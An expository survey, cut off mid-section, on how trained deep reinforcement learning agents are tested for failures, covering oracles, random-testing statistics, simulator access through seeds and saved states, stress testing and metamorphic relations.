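# Testing deep reinforcement learning agents: methods for finding failures and their dependence on simulators

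## What it means to test a trained agent

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical score, or reward, after each action, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Researchers have trained such agents to play games, to walk in a simulated body and to drive. After training, a tester keeps the network's weights fixed, puts the agent into one situation after another and looks for those in which it fails. Most testing happens in a simulator, a program that computes the next state of the environment and the reward from the current state and the agent's action.

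A programmer can often find a fault in ordinary code by reading it, but this rarely works with a neural network because its weights are not written as readable rules. There are also far too many situations to test them all, so testers have to choose which ones to try. Testing methods differ mainly in how they choose.

### A parking task as a decision process

*Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) covers three tasks, one of which is parking a car. The car starts near the middle of a lot with 20 bays, some occupied, and the agent must park it in a particular bay, facing the right way. The agent controls the throttle and the steering. At every time step, it loses reward in proportion to the car's distance from the target bay. It receives a fixed bonus on arrival and a large penalty if the car hits a parked one. Each run is called an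 episode and ends when the car is correctly parked, when it collides, or when time runs out.

The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a tuple ⟨S, A, R, P, γ, S_init⟩:

- S is the set of states. In the car park a state holds the car's position, speed and heading, the occupied bays and the target.
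- A is the set of actions, here every combination of throttle and steering.
- P is the transition function, which gives the next state from the current state and the action.
- R is the reward function, which scores each step.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less than early ones.
- S_init is the set of states in which an episode may begin.

The Markov assumption about P is that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the car got there. The policy, π, is the function that maps what the agent observes to an action. Training looks for a policy with a high expected return, where the return of an episode is the discounted sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … of its rewards. This objective has no separate term for failure, so a collision affects training only through the penalty that the designer attached to it.

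To test the parking agent, Biagiola and Tonella altered the simulator so they could set the starting situation from outside. Their environment configuration has four parts: the target bay, the car's initial heading as a fraction of a full turn, the list of occupied bays, and the car's initial position. The configuration [20, 0.0, {3, 5, 6, 8, 13}, (0.0, 0.0)] puts the car at the centre with a heading of zero, five parked cars around it and bay 20 as its goal. The simulator's developers rule out settings that make no sense. For example, no parked car may stand in the target bay, and the car must start far enough from the others to have room to manoeuvre.

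### Tests, verdicts and luck

Betten and colleagues define a test as a pair x = (s₀, key). The first element is the starting state, which in the car park follows from the configuration. The second is the random seed, a number that fixes every random draw the simulator will make. They also remove chance from the policy, by always taking the action that the network rates most likely. Running policy π on test x then produces the same record every time, a sequence τ = exec(x, π) of states, actions and rewards. The test oracle is a function from that record to a verdict:

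O(x, π) = TC(exec(x, π)), which equals 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure.

TC is the testing criterion. For the parking agent, this criterion is clearer than for most tasks. TC returns 0 if the record ends with the car in its bay at the right heading, and 1 if it ends with a collision or a timeout.

A test's result can depend on the random seed as well as the starting configuration. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, vary the starting configuration but run every test under one fixed seed. This makes each result repeatable, but a configuration that fails under one seed might pass under another, and vice versa. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, by Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), the tester chooses the configuration x but cannot control Z, which represents all the randomness in the agent and environment. Each configuration therefore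 has a probability of failure, and the agent's overall failure rate p is the average of that probability over the configurations that the environment normally produces.

Biagiola and Tonella met the same difficulty, because two of their three simulators gave different results on repeated runs. They ran the agent ten times on each configuration and counted a failure only if more than half of the runs failed. A simulated car that leaves the road in five of ten runs on the same track therefore passes the test. This rule is sensible for comparing search methods, where the aim is to find failures that reproduce, but it would be far too lenient as a standard for releasing a car.

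A tester can also learn something about the agent from a failure only if the test was solvable, meaning that some sequence of actions would have passed it. The limits on the parking configuration exist for this reason. When no such limits are available, Betten and colleagues count a test as solvable if at least one of a set of strong policies passes it. On four small arcade games, this check confirmed roughly 40% to 90% of the automatically generated tests as solvable, depending on the game. They suspect that many of the others were impossible, though the failure of fifteen good policies does not prove it.

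Betten and colleagues write the tester's problem as ⟨S, D, O, C, U⟩. S now stands for the system under test, and D for the domain of possible inputs, which for the parking agent means every valid configuration with every seed. O is the oracle. C holds the constraints, above all the simulator budget, which is the number of episodes or hours of simulation available to the tester. U measures the value of a set of tests, often as the number of failures it exposes. The task is to choose the tests from D that maximise U while satisfying the constraints in C.

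### Why a high average is weak evidence

Most published evaluations of reinforcement learning simply compare mean and median scores across tasks, as *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out. This is a reasonable way to rank training algorithms but a poor way to find out whether one agent is safe. Suppose the parking agent fails once in 10,000 episodes and each failure lowers its return by 100 points. Its average return would be only 0.01 points lower than that of an agent that never fails, which is too small a difference to detect given the ordinary variation between easy and awkward lots.

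Making the penalty realistic does not help much. Uesato and colleagues imagine a company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. If each mile earns 1 point and each accident loses 100 million, a car that crashes on average twice in 100 million miles has a true expected return of about −1 per mile, so the company should keep it off the road. But a trial of one million miles has a 98% chance of including no crash, in which case the measured average is exactly +1 per mile.

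The same problem appears more generally in statistical theory. If the loss per episode lies between 0 and a, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with confidence 1 − δ that the true average loss exceeds the measured average by at most ε, provided that the number of episodes n is at least a² ln(1/δ) / (2ε²). For losses between 0 and 1, about 15,000 episodes are enough for ε = 0.01 at 95% confidence. But the required number grows with the square of a, so if a crash is 100 million times as bad as anything in normal operation, the guarantee requires 10¹⁶ times as many episodes. This is a worst-case guarantee, and fewer episodes may be enough in practice, but Uesato and colleagues argue that any method that relies on uninformed random sampling has the same problem.

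Average return can mislead even a tester who only wants to choose between versions of one agent. Uesato and colleagues saved 50 versions of a simulated humanoid at different points in its training and measured how often each fell over. Return normally rises fairly steadily during training, but reliability did not, and the last version was not the most reliable. Getting trustworthy failure rates took 160,000 episodes per version and 231 days of processor time in total.

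Reward also has a practical drawback as a guide to failures. Lin and colleagues note that every successful episode earns the same reward in Cart Pole, a standard exercise in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. An episode in which the pole nearly fell scores the same as one in which it barely moved.

### The cost of random testing

The obvious remedy is to count failures instead of averaging rewards: draw configurations at random, run the agent on each, and stop when one fails. This is random testing, the baseline for every other method, and its cost follows from one formula. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance that n runs all pass is

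(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

If each run fails with probability p, the first failure arrives after 1/p runs on average, but there is still a 37% chance of seeing no failure in that many runs. A tester who wants a 95% chance of at least one failure must plan for about 3/p runs. Lin and colleagues found roughly the predicted average wait when they tested a Cart Pole agent. It failed 226 times in 100,000 random tests, which implies an average wait of 442 runs, and they measured an average of 491.5 over 20 repetitions.

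Random testing can take a very long time to find a failure in a good agent. Of five humanoid agents that Uesato and colleagues tested, the median one fell once in 110,000 episodes, and random testing would need 77 hours on average to find a fall. Even 300,000 episodes, more than the agent's whole training had used, would leave a 6.5% chance of finding no failure. Measuring the failure rate takes more episodes than finding one failure, and getting within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence took about 510,000 random episodes.

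Testers often see no failures. After n episodes without one, the 95% upper confidence limit on the agent's probability of failure per episode, p, is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and it comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Doctors use it too, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications. A tester who wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 episodes therefore needs 30,000 episodes without a failure, which take just under seven days at 20 seconds each. If one episode fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs about 47,000 episodes in total, with no second failure, to make the same claim.

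Seven days of simulation is feasible, and a hundred simulators running in parallel would finish in under two hours. But each further factor of ten in reliability requires ten times as many runs, and a hundredfold speed-up is harder to achieve on a physical robot.

The rule also shows how little a normal training run establishes. Biagiola and Tonella trained their agents until the last 100 episodes had all succeeded. One hundred successes support only the claim that the failure rate is below 3%. Even that claim is too strong here, because the policy was still changing during those episodes and training stopped as soon as the streak occurred, which may have been partly luck.

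All these figures apply only to the distribution from which the tester drew the configurations. An agent that completes 30,000 runs without failure in half-empty car parks may still fail often in full ones. Within that distribution, random testing gives an unbiased estimate of how often the agent fails, which cleverer methods tend not to do. A search that steers towards difficult configurations will find failures sooner, but the fraction of its tests that fail does not directly measure the failure rate in normal use. Uesato and colleagues recover that rate by weighting each result to correct for how much more often their search picked that configuration than random sampling would have.

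### The research so far

Biagiola and Tonella described random testing in 2023 as the usual practice. A tester who suspects a weakness can also write scenarios by hand. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing policies, gives the example of a spacecraft that begins its descent at high altitude with little fuel. Research has concentrated on generating such scenarios automatically, and most of it is recent. In *Testing reinforcement learning systems*, Sunba, Hassine and Ahmed (2026) reviewed 49 studies published between 2013 and May 2025, 57% of them from 2023 and 2024. They present their survey as the first on testing these systems, although *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) had covered a related topic.

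Sunba and colleagues found that research on testing deep reinforcement learning agents focuses on single agents and on robustness and safety, with little on whether an agent generalises or treats people fairly. They list eleven gaps, including a lack of validation in real-world applications. They also report that randomness makes fault detection inconsistent, and they criticise the field's reliance on simple tasks.

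The counts of test environments in their review, which Lin and colleagues reproduce, support that last complaint. Cart Pole appears in 12 papers and Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley, in 8. The driving simulator CARLA appears in 4. A Cart Pole configuration consists of four numbers, compared with 47 for the humanoid that Lin and colleagues tested. Cart Pole episodes are also much faster to run. About 490 of them took 15 seconds on Lin and colleagues' machine, so the 30,000 clean runs that take a week at 20 seconds each would take about a quarter of an hour. A method that halves the number of runs on Cart Pole therefore saves only a few minutes, and has to be justified by its use on slower simulators and rarer failures.

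## What the tools need from the simulator and the agent

Random testing needs little more from a simulator than the ability to run episodes. Methods that find failures in fewer runs usually need further access to the simulator or the agent. The table lists the main kinds of access, with the parking agent as the example.

| Access to | Kind of access | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Run an episode from the default start | Estimate how often the car fails on the lots that the simulator normally generates |
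| Simulator | Choose the configuration | Test one particular bay with both neighbouring bays occupied |
| Simulator | Fix the random seed | Repeat a collision exactly |
| Simulator | Read the full state | Measure how close the car came to each parked car |
| Simulator | Save and restore a state in mid-episode | Return to the moment before a collision and try other continuations |
| Simulator | Change the environment while the agent acts | Send a pedestrian behind the car as it reverses |
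| Agent | See its actions | Notice that the car accelerated towards an obstacle |
| Agent | Read its action values or gradients | Find the small change in the sensor readings that most alters the steering |
| Agent | Have the training log | Learn which situations led to failures during training |

### The reset and step interface

Most simulators for reinforcement learning research offer the same two commands. The first, `reset`, begins an episode and returns the agent's first observation. The second, `step`, takes an action, advances the simulation by one time step and returns the next observation, the reward, two flags that show whether the episode is over, and a dictionary of extra information. A random test calls `reset` once, then repeatedly gives the latest observation to the policy and the policy's action to `step` until one of the flags is true. OpenAI's Gym library made this pattern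 popular after 2016, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes its maintained successor, Gymnasium, as the standard interface for many environments.

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) relates the two commands to the mathematics of a decision process. Calling `reset` draws a starting state s at random and returns an observation of it. Calling `step` with action a draws the next state s′ from the transition function and returns the reward and an observation of s′. Neither command returns the state itself. This hardly matters in Cart Pole, because the observation contains the positions and velocities of the cart and pole. When an agent plays a video game from the screen, however, both the agent and its tester receive only an image.

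A tester cannot always tell from the two flags whether the agent failed. The `terminated` flag is true when the task reaches a state that ends it, and `truncated` is true when something outside the task, usually a time limit, ends the episode early. In Mountain Car the flags are enough to separate a pass from a failure, because the car either reaches the hilltop or runs out of time. But *Env*, a page in the Farama Foundation's reference documentation for Gymnasium, gives both reaching a goal and walking into lava as examples of termination. Parking a car correctly and crashing it would both set `terminated` to true, so the tester needs other information to tell them apart.

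`reset` also accepts two optional arguments, `seed` and `options`. The Farama Foundation advises users to pass a seed only once, just after creating the environment. This suits training, where the agent should keep meeting new situations, but it makes tests hard to repeat. With a single seed, the random draws in the 500th test depend on how many draws the first 499 used, so repeating that test means rerunning the first 499. Passing a seed at every `reset` instead makes each test repeatable on its own.

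The `options` argument could carry a whole environment configuration, but each environment's developer decides what it accepts. In the classic control tasks, such as Cart Pole and Mountain Car, it changes the range from which `reset` draws the starting state, according to the Farama Foundation's *v21 to v26 Migration Guide*. A tester can use this to make starts more or less extreme, but it is a clumsy way to request one particular start.

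### Choosing where an episode begins

Biagiola and Tonella got control of the starting situation by altering their simulators' code. *Gimitest* offers a way to avoid this. The tool officially requires only `reset` and `step`, although the paper acknowledges that most environment interfaces do not let a tester define the initial conditions. It gets round the problem with a wrapper, which replaces both commands with versions that also run the tester's own code. When a program calls the wrapped `reset`, five things happen in order:

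1. The tester's code can run a check.
2. It can change the environment's settings.
3. The original `reset` runs and draws an ordinary starting state.
4. The tester's code can run another check.
5. It can overwrite parts of the new starting state before the agent takes its first action.

The last of these lets the tester control how an episode starts. In a demonstration on Lunar Lander, in which an agent lands a spacecraft by firing its engines, *Gimitest* kept the landscape fixed and changed only the initial push on the craft. Two numbers between −1,000 and 1,000 set the horizontal and vertical force. The agent landed safely after most pushes, but random tests showed it was especially unreliable when the push was down and to the right. The wrapper treats `step` the same way, so the tester can also change the environment or corrupt the agent's observations at any point in the episode.

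However, this requires more than two commands. The wrapper changes variables inside a running Python object, so those variables must exist, the tester must know their names, and changing them must actually change the simulated world. Lunar Lander meets these conditions, but a driving simulator such as CARLA, which runs as a separate program, may not, and *Gimitest* has not been studied with simulators of that type. The tester must also check whether the original `reset` computes the first observation before the change, because that observation would then describe a situation that no longer exists.

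Some simulators have no meaningful variables to change. The Arcade Learning Environment, a widely used set of Atari games, runs the original game code in an emulator. It exposes a game's state either as a screen image of 160 by 210 pixels or as 1,024 bits of memory, and does not identify which bits hold the position of the ball. *TOYBOX* (Foley, Tosch and colleagues, 2018) rewrites some of the games so that a tester can export the state at any moment, edit it in terms of balls, bricks and paddles, and restart the game from the edited state.

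Foley and colleagues examined beliefs about agents that play Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. The greatest rewards come from opening a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around above it. Mnih and colleagues, who had trained a well-known earlier agent, speculated that it was learning to tunnel deliberately. Foley and colleagues trained two agents, for 10 million and 50 million steps, and gave each of them boards on which a tunnel was complete except for one brick. They placed the tunnel in every possible position and ran 30 trials for each. An agent that tunnelled deliberately should have aimed at the remaining brick. Wherever the tunnel was, the first agent tended to send the ball to the right of the screen and the second to the centre. The second agent averaged 777 points out of a possible 864, a score that would not have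 revealed this habit.

Editing the state can also produce tests that no agent could pass. When Foley and colleagues varied the angle at which the ball starts, both agents scored nothing on horizontal launches. Breakout has no gravity, so the ball bounced from side to side forever without reaching the bricks or the paddle. A rewritten simulator may also differ from the original. Foley and colleagues considered it nearly impossible to reproduce the physics of the Atari games bug for bug. They trained their agents on the rewritten game, so the results are a fair test of those agents but weaker evidence about agents trained on the emulator.

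### Steering a simulator through its seeds

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, worked with much less access. They tested prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They received the system as a compiled program that kept its state hidden between calls, and they could neither read nor set the simulator's state. They wanted to find the most likely sequence of random disturbances that would bring two aircraft dangerously close together, and they searched for it by training an adversary to choose the disturbances.

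Their solution was to control the simulator only through the seeds of its pseudorandom number generator, the algorithm that supplies its random draws. Lee and colleagues define a seed-action simulator as one with three functions:

- `Initialize` puts the simulator into a fixed starting state.
- `Step` takes a seed, uses it to draw the next disturbance, and moves the simulation on by one time step. It returns the probability of that disturbance, whether a failure has occurred, and the miss distance, which measures how close the simulation is to a failure.
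- `IsTerminal` reports whether the episode is over.

The searching program chooses a seed at every step. It has no access to the state, but it can identify a state by the list of seeds that led to it. To return to the state after step 20, it calls `Initialize` and replays the same 20 seeds. It can then try a different 21st seed. When it finds a failure, the list of seeds is enough to reproduce it.

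This only works if the simulator is exactly repeatable, which means that every random draw must come from the generator that the seed controls. If one component takes its random numbers from the computer's clock instead, the same 20 seeds lead to a slightly different state each time, and the search averages the results of different situations as if they were one. A list of seeds that once led to a collision may not lead to one when replayed. Biagiola and Tonella had trouble with unrepeatable runs, so this is a practical concern.

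Unlike changing the configuration, changing the seed does not let a tester adjust a test gradually, because neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances. Adding one to the seed, for example, cannot be relied on to make a nearly fatal gust of wind slightly stronger. Methods that improve a test by small changes therefore need to set the disturbance directly.

The scheme that Lee and colleagues propose needs a simulator whose global seed can be set, and its `Step` command must return the probability of each disturbance and detect a failure. Lee and colleagues present only the first of these as a requirement. The miss distance is optional, though the search may be much slower without it. Gymnasium, the standard interface, is also a poor fit because it accepts a seed only at `reset`. The Farama Foundation explains that some emulators cannot change their random number generator within an episode.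 Where an environment uses Gymnasium's built-in generator, a user can replace it by hand between steps, but this again requires access beyond the two standard commands.

*Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) removed another restriction, the fixed starting state, by letting `Initialize` accept a chosen start. Its example was a car approaching a pedestrian crossing from between about 26 and 44 metres away. An earlier version of the adversary had needed the simulator's internal state and a separate training run for each starting situation. The new version used the starting situation and its own past actions instead. These determine the current state only if the adversary controls all the randomness and the system under test always responds in the same way.

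### Returning to a moment inside an episode

Learning theorists call the ability to return to an earlier state "local simulator access". *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) contrasts it with ordinary online interaction, in which every episode begins in a state drawn from the normal starting distribution and the learner can reach later states only through its own actions. With local simulator access, the learner can begin an episode from any state it has already visited. The access is "local" because it is limited to those states.

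Mhammedi and colleagues prove that with local access, some training problems can be solved in a manageable number of episodes, which earlier work could not guarantee. One reason is that the learner can take the same action from the same state many times and average the outcomes. They also cite Go-Explore, a training method that returns to promising states and explores from there. On Montezuma's Revenge, a difficult Atari game, it beat the best agents trained by ordinary interaction by a wide margin.

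These results concern training, but the same operation is useful to a tester. Suppose the parking agent gets into an awkward position at step 900 of a 1,000-step episode. To estimate how often it crashes from there, a tester runs 100 continuations of 100 steps each. With a saved state, this takes 10,900 steps, 900 to reach the position and 10,000 for the continuations. Without one, the tester must replay the first 900 steps every time, which brings the total to 100,000, and must rely on the replay being exact. A search that backtracks from a dead end to an earlier state benefits in the same way.

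A restored state has a clear advantage over an edited one because the simulator has already reached it, while an edited state may be impossible in normal play.

A saved game state may not include the state of the random number generator. The Atari emulator's source code, in Docs.rs' *ale-sys 0.1.2*, has a function that copies the game without the generator. Restoring such a copy twice can lead to two different outcomes. This is useful for estimating the probability of a crash from a given position, but reproducing a particular crash requires the generator's state as well.

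Some newer environments make all this easy. In *Jaxnasium* (2026), `reset` returns the full state along with the observation, and `step` takes a state, an action and a random key and returns the next state. Because the environment has no hidden state, a tester can save a state by storing a variable and restore it by passing that variable back in. The tester can also read the state at any time and choose the randomness at every step. The environment restarts automatically when an episode ends, so the observation returned with the last step belongs to the next episode, and the tester has to get the final observation from the extra information. Gymnasium has a similar optional interface, but developers have to write their environments to use it, and most older simulators keep their state hidden.

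### What the tester can see of the agent

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three levels of access to the agent. Black-box testing uses neither the agent's internals nor its training data. Data-box testing uses only the training data, and white-box testing uses both.

Training data can be valuable because an agent fails often while learning, whereas a well-trained agent may fail too rarely to provide examples. Zolfagharian and colleagues use episodes from training, along with random runs of the finished agent, to teach a classifier which episodes are likely to contain a failure. Some training failures are misleading because the agent was still exploring at random and had not finished learning. They therefore sample each training episode with a probability proportional to its position in training.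 With 1,000 episodes, about three quarters of the sample comes from the second half of training.

The data-box method needs the agent's estimates for each action as well as a log. It was designed for agents that estimate the total reward they expect from each available action and choose the action with the highest estimate. The method uses these estimates to decide which states the agent treats as alike. It divides each estimate by a constant d, rounds up, and groups two states together if the results match for every action. With d = 5, estimates of 12 and 14 both become 3, while 16 becomes 4. It also measures how certain the agent was by comparing the probability of the chosen action with that of the runner-up. A product that outputs only its chosen action would not supply these estimates or probabilities, even if its maker handed over the full training log.

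Gradients require the most access, because computing them exactly requires the network's weights. A gradient measures how the network's output would change if each input changed slightly. *Gimitest* demonstrates them on Mountain Car with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every input by a small fixed amount in whichever direction most disturbs the agent's choice. The agent was most vulnerable near the start and while building momentum to leave the valley.

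### Products from other companies, and physical robots

A tester who buys an agent from another company usually loses access to its internals before anything else. Zolfagharian and colleagues note that the internals of proprietary or third-party models are often unavailable. They argue that testers often have the training data, though a company that keeps its network secret may have the same reasons to withhold that data. The tester can still observe the agent's behavior and, if it runs as software, connect it to their own simulator. Lee and colleagues tested the aircraft system this way, without seeing its internals. The simulator may also come from a third party, and Koren and Kochenderfer point out that many realistic simulators are large, complicated programs whose internal state is hard to expose.

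A tester with access to a physical robot's network can still read its action values and compute its gradients, but loses most of the simulator's conveniences. A random seed cannot reproduce friction or wind. Sensors show only part of the state, and the tester cannot save the state of a falling robot and restore it repeatedly. The tester can choose the starting situation by placing the robot and the objects around it, but only approximately, and can change the environment during an episode by pushing the robot or moving an obstacle. Each episode runs in real time, and someone has to set up the next one.

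Many of the most informative tests of an autonomous car cannot be run in the real world. Koren and Kochenderfer attribute this to the rarity of dangerous events, the cost of failures and the ethics of causing them. Testers could instead replay recordings of a real system, but Zolfagharian and colleagues point out that recordings of unsafe states are hard to obtain, and conclude that testing a safety-critical agent often requires a simulator.

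## Deciding whether a run is a failure

A tester who can choose where an episode starts and repeat it exactly still needs an oracle, which is a way to decide from the record of a run whether it passed or failed. Many tasks don't end as clearly as parking, where the car is either parked correctly or not. Even when the ending is clear, a failed run does not show that a better agent would have passed.

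### Safety conditions and reward thresholds

The simplest oracle is a list of forbidden states. In *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022), a run fails if any state in it satisfies a condition such as "the car has hit something". *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) counts a Cart Pole run as a failure when the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units. The tester needs to read the state but does not need to know what the agent should have done. Rules about order, such as stopping at a junction before crossing it, require an oracle that checks the whole record of the run, because a condition on single states cannot express them.

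The tester must also decide how long to watch each run. In experiments on arcade games, Betten and colleagues counted a failure only if the game ended within ten steps of the start. This ties each failure closely to its starting state, but it also means that a run passes if the agent loses on the eleventh step.

Where a task has no forbidden states, testers often set a minimum reward instead. In Acrobot, the agent swings a two-link pendulum up to a target height and loses one point per step until it gets there. He et al. count a total below −100 as a failure, so the agent fails if it takes more than about 100 steps. Their agent averaged −81.3, fairly close to the threshold. Two hours of testing found about 1,184 failures in Acrobot and 77 in Cart Pole, but the ratio of these counts does not measure the agents' relative safety, because reaching the target a few steps late does no damage and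 a threshold of −120 would have produced fewer failures from the same Acrobot agent.

### Failures that no agent could have avoided

If a car starts one metre from a wall at full speed, every agent will crash, however it was trained. Unsolvable tests like this waste simulator time and inflate the failure count.

Eniser and colleagues count a state s as a bug in policy π only if another policy would be less likely to fail from s. Formally, this means P(π, s) > P*(s), where P(π, s) is the probability that π fails when it starts in s, and P*(s) is the lowest failure probability that any policy could achieve from s. P*(s) is hard to compute because it requires finding the best possible policy, which is what training was supposed to do.

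In practice, testers settle for evidence that a particular test is solvable. They can restrict the configurations in advance, try other agents, or search for a sequence of actions that succeeds.

Excluding unsolvable tests can greatly reduce the number of failures counted. On Lunar Lander, Eniser and colleagues generated test states by running the simulator for up to 25 steps of partly random actions, so a crash was sometimes already unavoidable when the agent took over. They then searched for ways to avoid the agent's crashes from the same starting states, and concluded that at least half of the crashes were unavoidable and therefore not faults of the agent.

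Randomness makes it harder to say whether a failure was avoidable. Suppose a driver must choose between two lanes, and another car will enter one of them at random. The driver sensibly picks the lane that is usually safer, but under one random seed the other car enters it and they collide. A policy that always picks the other lane would have avoided the collision. Eniser and colleagues call this a seed-bug, meaning that the agent fails under a fixed seed and some other policy succeeds under the same seed. A seed-bug can be bad luck, but detecting one takes much less computation than detecting a difference in failure probabilities. On Lunar Lander, 98% of the seed-bugs that their basic method reported also qualified as ordinary bugs under their test.

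### Making the task easier

Metamorphic testing checks a program without knowing the correct output, by comparing its outputs on related inputs. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) illustrates this with a program that computes factorials. If the program returns r for n!, it should return r × (n + 1) for (n + 1)!. The program is wrong if this relation fails, but it may still be wrong if the relation holds, because both answers can be off by the same factor.

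Some early tests of driving systems related a change in the input to a change in the action. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* describes how Zhang and colleagues transformed road images in 2018 to show rain or snow and looked for inconsistent behaviour. Such a relation might require the car to slow down by 25% in the rain, so someone has to know how the correct action changes.

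Eniser and colleagues relate the outcomes of whole episodes instead. If an agent succeeds at a task, it should also succeed when the task is made easier. They tried this on a simple driving game called Highway. The agent travels along a road with a slow right lane and a fast left lane, and must reach the end without a collision. The other cars never change lane or speed. A test could go as follows:

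1. The agent starts in the right lane behind a slow car, with another car ahead of it in the left lane. The tester fixes the random seed and runs the agent. It stays in its lane, slows down and reaches the end of the road.
2. The tester restores the starting state, removes the car ahead in the left lane and sets the same seed.
3. The agent now pulls out to overtake, and a faster car coming up the left lane hits it.

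The agent could have avoided this crash by driving exactly as it did in the first run, because the second run has one fewer car and the remaining cars behave as before. The second run is therefore a seed-bug, and the tester did not need to know the best way to drive to identify it.

The same reasoning works with probabilities. Let t be an easier version of s, which means that any policy for s can be adapted to do at least as well from t. The best achievable failure probability cannot then be higher at t than at s. If the agent nevertheless fails more often from t,

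P(π, t) > P(π, s) ≥ P*(s) ≥ P*(t),

so t is a bug. Suppose the agent crashes in 10% of runs from s and 40% from t. Some policy crashes in at most 10% of runs from t, so at least 30 percentage points of the agent's failures there were avoidable.

To test a given state, Eniser and colleagues make it harder, for example by adding a car at a safe distance. They try up to 500 harder versions and report a bug if the agent does better on any of them than on the original. When the agent passes the original state, they can also make it easier and look for new failures, which turned up many more seed-bugs. The changes have to be small, because an agent that copes with heavy traffic will probably cope with an empty road, so comparing the two rarely exposes a bug.

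Highway is small enough for the right answers to be computed exactly. Averaged over eight runs, the metamorphic method found 553 of the 589 bugs among its test states, and the seed-bug version found 71 of 80. A simpler rule, under which the agent should not change its action when the task becomes easier, correctly identified only 40 seed-bugs.

The probability version estimates each failure probability from 50 runs, so one state can require 50 + 500 × 50 = 25,050 episodes, while the seed-bug version needs at most 501. The estimates can also be wrong by chance. Suppose the agent's true failure probability is 10% from a state and from all its harder versions, and it fails in 5 of the first 50 runs. Each harder version then has a 43% chance of producing fewer than 5 failures, and this is almost certain to happen at least once in 500 comparisons. Eniser and colleagues considered 50 runs reasonable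 for their games and left confidence bounds to later work.

The method also depends on the change making the task easier. Removing a car from Highway makes the task easier because the other cars do not react. In a simulator with realistic traffic, the driver behind the removed car might speed up into the gap and create a new danger. The method also cannot detect an agent that fails on every version of a task. The tester also has to set the state and the seed.

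*Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) removes the need to design relations by hand, but only for classical planning, where a formal model lists every action with its preconditions, effects and cost. The method uses this model to compute a bound on how much more the best plan can cost from one state than from another. Suppose an obstacle adds at most 2 to the cost of the best plan. If the agent's plan costs 10 without the obstacle and 15 with it, a plan costing at most 12 must exist with the obstacle, so the agent's plan costs at least 3 more than necessary. On a set of satellite planning tasks, comparisons with altered states exposed suboptimal plans in 43% of the tested states. Searching directly for better plans exposed them in 55%, and combining search with shared cost bounds exposed them in 58%.

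Metamorphic relations can also reveal problems in runs that a success test would pass. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) applied five relations to five models that control robot arms from camera images and written instructions, in more than 11,000 simulated runs. Checking whether the robot completed its task was a good way to judge the result, while the relations showed how consistently and safely it moved. The thresholds for an acceptable difference still needed manual tuning.

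### A panel of reference policies

Comparing an agent with other agents on the same test is another way to separate bad decisions from impossible situations. Betten and colleagues use a panel of trained policies to choose tests in a method they call Multi-Policy Test Case Selection. The score of test x for a panel Π of m policies is

difficulty(x, Π) = (number of policies that fail x) / m, if at least one policy passes,

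difficulty(x, Π) = 0, if all of them fail.

A test scores highest when only one policy passes it. With five policies, that score is 0.8. If all five fail, the score is 0, because there is no evidence that the test is solvable.

Betten and colleagues trained more than 100 policies for each of four games: Asterix, Breakout, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They ranked the policies by average score and assigned the best alternately to two groups. They used 15 policies to select the tests and a separate group of 20 to measure how hard those tests were. For comparison, they also selected tests that one particular policy failed but some other policy could pass.

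Tests chosen by the panel were harder for the second group in all four games. When a genetic algorithm generated the candidates by altering earlier tests, the failure rate was higher by about 23 percentage points in Asterix, 15 in Breakout, 14 in Seaquest and 6 in Space Invaders. When the candidates came from MDPFuzz, an existing testing tool run against a single policy, the differences were 5, 17, 10 and 6 points, in the same order. An agent's failures were sometimes specific to it. In Breakout, when one policy failed a test, only about a quarter of the others also failed it, compared with about 88% in Space Invaders.

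Choosing only the highest-scoring tests can produce many near-identical ones. The method therefore sorts tests into cells by how differently the panel's policies behave and how confident they are, and keeps the hardest test in each cell. In Space Invaders, this gave about 31 distinct observations per test, compared with about 2 when taking the 2,500 highest-scoring tests. In Breakout, it gave slightly fewer distinct observations than taking the highest-scoring tests. The computation needed for selection grows in proportion to the number of policies, but each extra policy adds less difficulty than the last.

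The score is unreliable for the hardest solvable tests. If only one in 50 comparable policies can pass a test, and successes are independent, there is a 74% chance that no policy in a panel of 15 will pass and the method will discard the test. Similarly trained policies may share a weakness, which would make this more likely. A test also counts as solvable if some policy merely meets the testing criterion. With a limit of ten steps, the policy only has to survive ten steps under one fixed seed, and it may fail soon afterwards.

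### A challenger trained on old test records

Training a panel from scratch takes a lot of computation. DELTA, a tool from He and colleagues, instead trains one opponent on records from earlier safety tests. It works in two phases.

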